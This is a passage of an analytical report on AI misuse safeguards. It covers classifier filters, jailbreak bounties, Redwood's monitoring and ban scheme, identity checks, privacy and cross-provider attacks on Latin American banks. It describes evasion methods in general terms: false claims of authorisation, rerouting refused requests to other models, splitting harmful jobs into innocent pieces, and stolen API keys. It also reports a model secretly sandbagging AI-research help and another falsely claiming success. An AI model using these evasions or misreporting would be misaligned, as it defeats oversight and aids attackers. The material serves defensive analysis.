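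In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. If the probe itself takes no computation, the average computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 of what running the larger classifier on all traffic would take, close to the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

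When the probe passes on an exchange, the system averages the probe's score with the separate classifier's, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. In tests on recorded attacks, the pair did better than either alone because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because they more often made mistakes on the same exchanges.

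### Attacks on the 2026 versions

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on each design, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted high-risk weaknesses rather than comparing success rates with and without the filter. An attack counted as a high-risk weakness if it drew answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of the questions. They also rebuilt the older system, which had separate input and output classifiers, for comparison.

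| System | Red-team queries | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost relative to the older design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

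About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system exposed one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

There is much stronger evidence that the newer designs are cheaper to run than that they are harder to break. Per query, people found high-risk weaknesses in the final system just over a quarter as often as in the older one, but there were only 14 discoveries in total. If both systems had been equally weak and the discoveries had fallen at random across all the queries, the final system would still have had one or none about 15% of the time. The bounties also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the Claude model that the filter protected.

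Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt older system, the fall is just under a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate designs. The rate is low by current standards, but at a billion tasks a day, 0.05% would mean 500,000 refusals.

### The British government's tests

Anthropic organised all of these bounties itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests the safeguards of many companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

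Experts now need more time to get past the safeguards on some systems. On one model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack against the safeguards on biological misuse. On another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute links such progress to the extra layers of protection that companies have added, including Constitutional Classifiers, and expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two unnamed models, so the 40-fold increase may partly reflect which company built each one.

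The thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties include the time of everyone who failed, so seven hours is better compared with the time behind a single success, such as the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk weakness in the final system. Even that comparison is rough, because the institute's experts break safeguards professionally.

Safeguards outside biology are often much weaker. In the institute's testing, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that it took about five hours to break them for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Greater capability hasn't closed the gap. Across the models in one public competition, the institute found almost no correlation between scores on hard science questions and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into defence. A more capable model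 may even be easier to attack if it can converse in a code that a weaker filter can't decode. Probes might reduce this problem because they use the protected model's own activations.

Safeguards against hacking have not fared much better. The institute's red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI provided, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

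The institute still considers strong filters worthwhile because they give governments and companies more time to prepare. Models with any given ability become cheaper to build every year, so a dangerous ability will eventually spread to systems with poor safeguards or none. Until then, filters can make the leading models hard to misuse, but their value depends on whether governments and companies use that time.

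### Whether filters could stop fraud and hacking

A Constitutional Classifier blocks only what its list prohibits. For the chemical-weapons filter, the researchers listed hacking, phishing, ransomware and bomb-making as allowed, so that the filter would learn to block only chemical-weapons content. This filter would have let through the bombing and grid plans in the GAO test, leaving the model's trained refusals to stop them.

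Anthropic could write another list for fraud or hacking, and Sharma and colleagues present this flexibility as one of the method's strengths. But the list has to describe harm by what appears in the conversation. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. A request to probe a company's server for weaknesses, however, is routine from the company's security staff and probably criminal from a stranger, and the wording may be the same. A fraudster posing as a supplier needs the same polite reminder about an unpaid invoice as the real supplier does.

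When honest users and criminals send the same request, a filter that has only the text must treat them the same way, so it either refuses the honest users or helps the criminals. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry because the text contained the information needed to classify it correctly, which smaller classifiers had failed to use. They cannot improve in the same way here, because the text doesn't show which users are honest.

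Some cybercrime is easier to describe. Ransomware that encrypts a hospital's files has few legitimate uses, so a list could forbid it by name. This fits the institute's observation that fields with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate work. The GPT-5.5 test used requests that OpenAI regarded as malicious, so it measured whether the safeguards held in clear cases, but not how many security engineers they would block in ambiguous ones.

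Agents add a further problem, because an agent carrying out a fraud mostly takes ordinary steps, such as opening an account, copying a file or sending a message. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions, and they leave open how well the filters would work elsewhere. Some participants in the 2025 bounty tried breaking a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, and an attacker could also spread those pieces over several accounts. To catch such an attacker, the developer would need to know who is asking, whether they have permission to, say, test a server, and what else they have been doing.

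## Catching and excluding misusers

As well as filtering text, a developer can track what each customer asks over weeks, ban those who seem to be planning harm and report them to the police. It can also limit its riskiest functions to users whose identity it has checked. In 2023 and 2024, AI safety researchers argued over whether such measures could make up for models that users know how to jailbreak.

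Aidan O'Gara thought developers needed more robust models to prevent a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon designed with AI help. A decade of research on adversarial robustness had mostly produced defences that other researchers soon broke. He argued that adding monitors does not solve this problem, because a monitor is itself a model and attackers can search for inputs that fool it too.

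Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, accepted most of this but not the conclusion. Their *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Greenblatt mostly wrote, argues that a company serving its models over the internet could manage with models no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. If an attacker needs hundreds of answers, the company's monitors have to catch him only once.

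### Redwood's plan for biology

The plan assumes a small team of non-experts who want to make a biological weapon and would get stuck without help. AI gives them the many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. Greenblatt estimates that this takes at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands.

The developer first removes virology and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) from the training data and checks that the resulting model knows little about them. If no customer needs an AI that can answer hard biology questions, the developer stops there. Otherwise, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the removed material and offers it as a separate service with its own rules.

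To use that service, customers must show a passport or similar ID. This makes it hard to open a second account after a ban, and it gives the police a name. The price is also higher, perhaps five times the usual, so people with ordinary questions go elsewhere and the extra revenue pays for monitoring. The developer trains the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, though the plan doesn't depend much on this.

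Several deliberately different AI monitors then examine the queries and answers. One may be as capable as the model that answers, and another weaker. One reads only the question, another reads only the answer, and others get a paraphrase or a copy with random parts missing. An attacker would need wording that works on the main model and still works in every version the monitors receive. But a monitor that sees less text is worse at detecting ordinary misuse, so the developer can't hide too much from it. To save money, the developer can pick a few of the monitors at random for each query.

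Biology experts read the queries that the monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total, along with a random sample. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company bans the user, refers the case to the FBI and considers suing. An attempted jailbreak is also enough for a permanent ban.

To test the scheme, red teams of biologists and AI experts try to send about 50 varied bioterrorism queries without getting caught. They know roughly how the scheme works, and they may practise on a copy built from open models, as a real attacker might.

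### The chance of getting caught

Redwood Research gives an example. Suppose that people can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, that a weapon takes 100 queries, and that the monitors pick out each of the attacker's queries with a probability of just 5%. If q is the chance of catching one query and n is the number he needs, the chance of catching him before he finishes is

1 − (1 − q)^n = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

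Monitors that miss 19 out of 20 dangerous queries still catch 99.4% of attackers. They would catch half of all attackers by the fourteenth query.

With many attackers, the odds look much worse. If 200 people try, each with a 0.6% chance of escaping, about 1.2 of them get through on average. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.994^200 ≈ 0.70

Greenblatt anticipates this objection and proposes that once more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapons are open, the company must either shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable. Whether this rule works depends on timing. If the attackers come one after another, the chance that any of the first four escapes is about 2%. But if all 200 start in the same week, some may finish before the fourth investigation opens.

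Fairly small improvements in monitoring make a large difference, because the attacker faces the same risk 100 times. Raising q from 5% to 9.4% would cut the chance that any of the 200 succeeds from 70% to 1%. But the calculation is just as sensitive to the number of queries that the harm requires. With q at 5%:

| Queries needed | Chance that one attacker finishes uncaught | Expected successes among 200 attackers |
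|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 120 |
| 30 | 21% | 43 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 300 | about 1 in 5 million | 0.00004 |

The plan would fail if a few brilliant answers were enough for someone to make a weapon. Greenblatt doubts that one to 30 queries would help much, but he says he is not a biosecurity expert and that this might be a crux of the disagreement.

Banning a user also takes longer than flagging a query. Someone who asks 100 questions in an afternoon will finish before an auditor reads them the next morning, so the plan suggests pausing users who have many queries awaiting review. If auditors then recognise the danger in four cases out of five, q falls to 4% and the expected number of successes among the 200 almost triples, to 3.4.

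### When one method fools every monitor

These figures assume that the monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching an attacker on each query. Suppose instead that one attacker in 20 gets caught on his first query, while the other 19 use phrasing that no monitor ever notices. A test on single queries would still show a 5% catch rate, but the company would catch only 5% of attackers instead of 99.4%, and 190 of the 200 would succeed.

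In a milder case, 2% of attackers have a method that fools every monitor. Four of the 200 then succeed no matter how many queries they need, and raising the ordinary catch rate doesn't stop them. About one more escapes by luck.

The red-team test with 50 queries is useful because it measures whole series of queries. If each query had an independent 5% chance of being caught, the company would catch a team within 50 queries 92% of the time. A much lower rate would mean that some method of avoiding detection was working repeatedly.

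The plan has two defences against such a method. The first is that the monitors differ from each other. The Constitutional Classifiers tests give this some support, since a probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. The second is that attackers lose their account at the first detected attempt, so they can't practise on the real system for long. Red-teamers needed far more queries to find a serious weakness in Anthropic's final filter than an attacker could send before losing the account. An attacker could still practise on a copy, however, and hope that the method also works on the real system.

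O'Gara replied that the plan still depends on automated monitors, and that weak ones make it expensive. He calculated the cost of having people read every query. A subscriber paying $20 a month might ask 300 questions. At 15 seconds each, reading them takes an hour and a quarter, which costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15. A monitor that exempted 99% of queries from human review would cut this cost by 99%, but this would be safe only if attackers couldn't get their own queries exempted.

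Greenblatt again answered that the monitors need to catch only about 5% of an attacker's queries. O'Gara thought models of the time could probably do that, but he worried that new kinds of attack might make monitoring harder, and he noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a scheme. They still disagreed about how well monitors would perform against people trying to fool them, which only experiments could settle.

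### Why cybercrime needs different monitoring

Thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI that isn't far better than they are does damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Redwood Research therefore suggests that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require limiting criminals to fewer than about 100,000 answered queries, or $1,000 of damage per query. A few hundred biology queries might contribute to an epidemic, so monitoring for cybercrime can miss far more queries than monitoring for biological misuse can.

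Monitoring for hacking has to cover far more traffic than monitoring for biology, because a company probably can't remove hacking skills from its main model and sell them separately, as the plan does with biology. Monitors that need little compute would have to check everything, while those that need more checked a random sample and anything that looked suspicious. People would read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. At a billion tasks a day, that is 100,000 tasks, which would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers at five minutes a task.

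Bans also work only if new accounts are hard for criminals to get. Suppose the monitors catch one criminal query in 1,000. An account then lasts 1,000 queries on average, so a gang that wants 100,000 answers needs about 100 accounts. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a passport, but it hardly slows the gang down if an email address is enough. Greenblatt concedes that companies may be unable to demand identification from all users of their main product. He suggests that they estimate the total damage from cybercrime queries and start demanding identification if the estimate gets too high.

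The figure of 100,000 also depends on AI not being far better than human hackers, an assumption that looked weaker by 2026. One of Anthropic's models found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. A single flaw like that could be worth more to a criminal than thousands of routine answers. Counting queries also works poorly for agents, because one instruction can start hours of work.

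### The head start for defenders

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. Anthropic judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave defenders access first, hoping they would fix important software before others had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

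By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain it. The model reported 23,019 flaws and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had carefully checked 1,752 of these serious flaws. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed.

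Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic points out that its count was early and probably missed some fixes, but it calls the shortage of people to check and repair flaws a genuine problem. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

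In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the project a publicity move, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would endanger users. This is a good reason for delay, but it means outsiders can't check most of the figures. Mozilla's comparison doesn't show that Mythos is better than other companies' models, because it includes only Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, which is better evidence that the model stood out, at least in attacking.

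The head start was short by the standards of software repair. People who find a software flaw normally give its maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing it, but Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone nine weeks after Project Glasswing began.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place when Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

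Unlike the public model in the Redwood plan, Fable has learned the dangerous biology, so a successful jailbreak can bring it out. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Fable also notifies users whenever the older model takes over. Honest customers should know this, but the notice also shows attackers immediately that their wording has failed. Greenblatt suggested similar rerouting for moderately suspicious queries and named this feedback to attackers as its drawback, since his plan relies on attackers being unable to learn from their failures.

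Many harmless requests triggered the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026). The latest version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

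OpenAI also divides its users this way, vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their work (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). In April it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), and it limits the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to vetted testers.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

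Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was responding to a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had alerted the White House. It also quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who hoped that Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable could return.

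Anthropic at first described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) adds that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The bypass therefore gave an attacker no new capability. Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and had an obvious interest in the result.

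Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak can therefore bypass the classifiers without causing harm, if it gets only those innocent requests through.

Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but flags ordinary programming work more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July, after customers had gone without it for more than two weeks because of a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. If a large part of the economy had relied on Fable, the suspension could have done more harm than the jailbreak.

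### How Anthropic checks users

At first, organisations got into Project Glasswing by invitation or by lobbying Anthropic, which Axios says they did for two months. Since October, they have been able to apply through a formal programme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
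|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

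Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must prove it has a security programme, name the head of its testing team and provide evidence of skill, such as certificates or a past test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top level.

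Approved users still may not extort anyone, interfere in elections or destroy data on a large scale. Their employers must also protect the accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen key.

These checks help with requests that look the same from a security tester and a criminal, because the developer knows who is asking. Anthropic checks the organisation and its testers, but it still relies on the organisation's word that each target has agreed to the test. A dishonest employee could use the model on a system he has no permission to test, and Anthropic would have to detect this from his activity.

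### What monitoring costs in privacy

An AI developer has to keep records to detect misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. It says that it uses the data only for safety, doesn't train models on it, logs every time an employee looks at it and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reports that the rule also applied to business customers who previously had agreements that Anthropic would retain nothing.

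Greenblatt accepts that privacy could prevent companies from monitoring their main products. He suggests removing some personal details before people read the queries, but thinks users should expect no privacy from powerful models, much as they expect none when they email a contractor. The comparison is weaker for an AI that does most of a firm's work, because a contractor receives only the emails about his own job, while the AI company could hold a month of records from the firm's lawyers, engineers and accountants.

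Honest users would also face human review fairly often. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a biologist who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 63% chance of having at least one read by a stranger.

Anthropic has exempted some organisations from retention, and they can still use the cyber programme for internal work. It also plans to let eligible customers keep the records on cloud systems they control. This would protect customers' secrets better, but it would also make monitoring depend more on the customer, which is a weakness if the misuser works for that customer.

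### Who gets left out, and who decides

Some honest defenders cannot pass the checks. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get only the lowest level of access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a credited discovery must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic also considers the laws of an organisation's country and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions are sensible, but a hospital's security team in an excluded country may be defending the same software as an approved American team.

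Being excluded will do users more harm as AI does more of the work. A security firm that fails the check today can still have its staff test systems by hand. If its competitors' AI eventually does the same job in a fraction of the time, being refused access could put the firm out of business.

Identity checks also make it easier to exclude people for other reasons. In June, Anthropic had to cut off every user because it couldn't tell who was foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies and their customers should now consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. A company with such checks could have obeyed the order without interrupting its American customers, but governments might give such orders more readily if fewer of their own citizens noticed.

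A company's own interests can affect its judgement of who is trustworthy. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 deliberately gave less effective help with requests related to developing advanced language models, without telling users. The people affected included researchers who might compete with Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the company's apology and its promise to make the limits visible, but wanted it to drop them altogether.

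Security products raise a similar conflict. Anthropic sells a scanner, Claude Security, that lets its enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, Help Net Security reports. Other firms need Anthropic's approval for each product they build on the model, and they can't yet apply to sell one that lets customers give the model instructions directly. This restriction has a safety reason, because such a product would give the model's abilities to people Anthropic hasn't checked. But Anthropic decides how much of that risk is acceptable in its competitors' products as well as its own.

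When the government suspended Fable, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Applicants to its own programme have fewer protections. They can reapply seven days after a refusal, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

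## The attacks on Latin American banks with agents from several companies

Banning a misuser achieves little if he can finish the job with another company's model. In October 2026, the security company Straiker described a criminal group, CyberCartel, that had prepared for such bans by building a network of AI agents on Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The group, which has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012, used the agents against more than 400 banks, payment apps and other financial firms. *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, in The Information, was the first press report.

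### What the agents did

Straiker's *CARLIY0S* is named after the attack system, which gave each agent its own role. Five Grok agents collected data on the targets. Four Claude agents compared ways of attacking and debated which targets to choose, and an arbiter agent made the final decision. Another Claude model coordinated the operation from inside a programming app, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*. SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that the agents stole passwords and customer data and got into bank accounts with very little human involvement.

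People set all this up by adapting a free program for automated security testing, giving the models their roles and writing attack code of their own. It is less clear what they did once an attack had begun, including whether anyone approved the targets or moved money out of the accounts.

To get the models to cooperate, the group described its attacks as academic research, authorised tests or a company's checks on its own systems, and it operated behind a front company called Hexagon Security Labs Mexico. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that criminals could often get a model's help just by claiming to own the equipment they were attacking or by calling the job a hacking contest. In an earlier theft of Mexican government records, the attackers needed only 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of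 Mexican government*.

Sometimes the models refused anyway. When Claude refused a request, the system sent it to Kimi, and when Kimi refused too, the system ran the group's own attack code. A refusal therefore didn't end the attack, and the group lost only what the model could do better than its replacement. That may still be a lot, because fixed code can't adapt to a defence its author didn't expect.

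### How strong the evidence is

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Straiker, which sells protection against attacks on AI agents and lists banking among its customers' industries. Straiker had unusually direct evidence, including the group's scripts and model settings. On 24 September it obtained a copy of the group's database of stolen data, which held 4,493 records. DonanımHaber reports that The Information examined records of sensitive data stolen from one institution, which gives some outside support for at least one theft.

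Reports disagree about the other institutions. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* claims that the group stole passwords and details from more than 400 of them. Business Today warns that the group targeted 400 institutions but did not necessarily breach them all. The database fits this more cautious account. It would hold only about 11 records for each of the 400 institutions, and most of the records are email addresses, which the agents might have found without breaking in anywhere. The group may have kept other databases, though. DonanımHaber notes that there are no figures for how many break-ins succeeded or how much money was taken.

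Straiker did not name the banks, and Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that the damage and the responsibility of those accused still need independent confirmation. Attribution was already difficult before the group used AI. Darktrace's earlier investigation, *Countering the Cartel*, found that CyberCartel may have shared servers with another group, Fenix, which made it extremely hard to tell the two groups' attacks apart.

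Anthropic investigated after receiving Straiker's report and said it had blocked the hackers. According to Straiker, it did so by revoking a compromised credential, which suggests that the group was using somebody else's login. Accounts of xAI's response differ. SBS reports that the AI companies said they had blocked the group at once, but does not name xAI separately. Infobae and Business Today report only that xAI was looking into the activity. These statements support the claim that the group used the models, but not the figure of 400.

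### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic had described a similar operation a year earlier, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed that operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group's operators posed as employees of a legitimate security firm and gave Claude small technical tasks without revealing their purpose.

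| | GTG-1002 | CyberCartel |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Espionage | Apparently money |
| Targets | About 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies | More than 400 Latin American financial firms |
| Successful break-ins | A small number, according to Anthropic | No published count |
| Models | Claude | Claude, Grok and Kimi |
| Work done by AI | 80% to 90%, according to Anthropic | Most of it, but without a figure |
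| Who discovered it | Anthropic, through its own monitoring | Straiker, from the group's own systems |

Outside experts questioned how much had changed. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces other defenders could look for, and that the attackers had used ordinary tools. Dan Tentler, another researcher, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic itself reported that Claude's output sometimes falsely indicated that it had working passwords, so people had to check the results. The 80% to 90% figure also measures only AI's share of the hands-on work. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, and an attack may depend more on those few decisions than on thousands of routine commands.

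Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because all of the group's AI work went through Claude, at a speed no human team could match. CyberCartel apparently went undetected for longer. Its database included more than 270 reports on victims' security from May to September 2026, and Anthropic revoked the credential only after Straiker's report in October. The group's false claims of authorisation and borrowed login may explain the delay better than its spreading its work over three companies. Claude models weighed the attacks and coordinated the operation, so Anthropic's own traffic probably contained much of the plan.

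### Splitting a job into harmless pieces

GTG-1002's small tasks are an example of a problem that better filters cannot remove. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in *LLM Censorship*. Let P be the set of all outputs that a filter allows, and let x be a harmful text outside P. The filter blocks x. But suppose that a user can assemble x from the pieces

x₁, x₂, …, xₖ

and that every piece is in P. He asks for each piece in a separate conversation and joins them himself. The filter has judged every piece correctly, and he still has x. To stop him, the developer would have to remove at least one piece from P, which would also take it away from everyone who needs it for honest work. Software is the clearest case, because a malicious program consists largely of functions that ordinary programs also contain.

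The argument rules out a guarantee of safety, but a filter can still be useful. Some harmful texts contain a piece that has almost no innocent use, and a filter can block that piece. The user also has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, which a novice may not know.

Another model may be able to supply it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that accepts them but can't do the difficult parts. A person divided some tasks between the two models. For other tasks, the weak model wrote harmless questions related to the harmful task and used the strong model's answers as worked examples. On tasks such as writing hacking scripts, the pair succeeded much more often than either model alone. The strong model did nothing its developer would object to, so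 it would have passed a safety test run on it alone.

### An invented fraud with three providers

Suppose a fraudster wants a building firm to pay a supplier's next invoice into his own account. He asks company A's model to list the firm's suppliers and the staff who handle payments, as a salesman might. He asks company B's model for a polite letter telling customers that a business has changed banks, then fills in the names and account number himself. Company C's agent manages his email and answers questions about delivery dates and invoice numbers.

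Suppose further that one customer in 100,000 is a fraudster, and that each of the three requests is 30 times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. A company that receives only one of them should put the chance of fraud at about 1 in 3,300, which is too low to justify even a phone call. If the three requests are unrelated among honest customers, a company that received them all could multiply the evidence:

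odds of fraud = (1 / 99,999) × 30 × 30 × 30 ≈ 0.27

That is a probability of about 21%, which is easily high enough to justify a human review. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because some honest businesses need all three services.

Attackers already divide their work between AI providers, though not always to hide it. The attackers who stole Mexican government records used Claude to find weaknesses and write code, and ChatGPT to make sense of the stolen documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes an attacker who broke into South Korean financial firms in September and October 2026 with a testing tool that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. In other sessions he used Grok and a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He also asked Claude where to sell the data, which a bank's own investigator might ask too.

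### Remembering earlier sessions

An obvious defence against splitting is to judge a customer's requests together. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a case where even a brief memory of the previous session might have helped. Claude stopped working for a suspected ransomware operator when it recognised that he was in a live system without confirmed permission. He opened a new session, said he had permission to test the system and repeated the request, and Claude complied.

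The developer could carry such a refusal over to later sessions on the same account, and ask for proof of permission when the user claims it only after a refusal. This would delay some honest testers, who also forget to mention their permission at first. These measures would not be enough to catch a job split into many small pieces, because no single piece leads to a refusal. To catch one, the developer has to keep records of weeks of work and search them for patterns, which reduces privacy, as Anthropic's 30-day records already do.

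The remembered history also has to belong to the person using the account. Help Net Security describes another operation that scanned the internet for exposed passwords and access keys, including keys to AI services, and collected 2,975 working ones in seven weeks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) warns that criminals probably want stolen credentials to make their activity appear to come from the legitimate account holder. An attacker with several such keys can spread a job across several strangers' histories, and identity checks that those strangers have already passed won't stop him.

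### Sharing threat data between companies

No company's own memory covers what an attacker does elsewhere. AI companies could tell each other whom they have banned. In the Redwood example, with 100 queries and a 5% chance of catching each one, an attacker who has a single provider finishes 0.6% of the time. If he can use three equally good providers that share nothing, he simply moves on after each ban. He then finishes unless the monitors catch him three times:

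0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.12

So his chance rises twentyfold, to 12%. Splitting the job into innocent pieces also makes each query harder to catch, so the table includes a case where the probability is only 1%:

| Chance of catching one query | No sharing | Two of the three share bans | All three share bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 92% | 74% | 37% |

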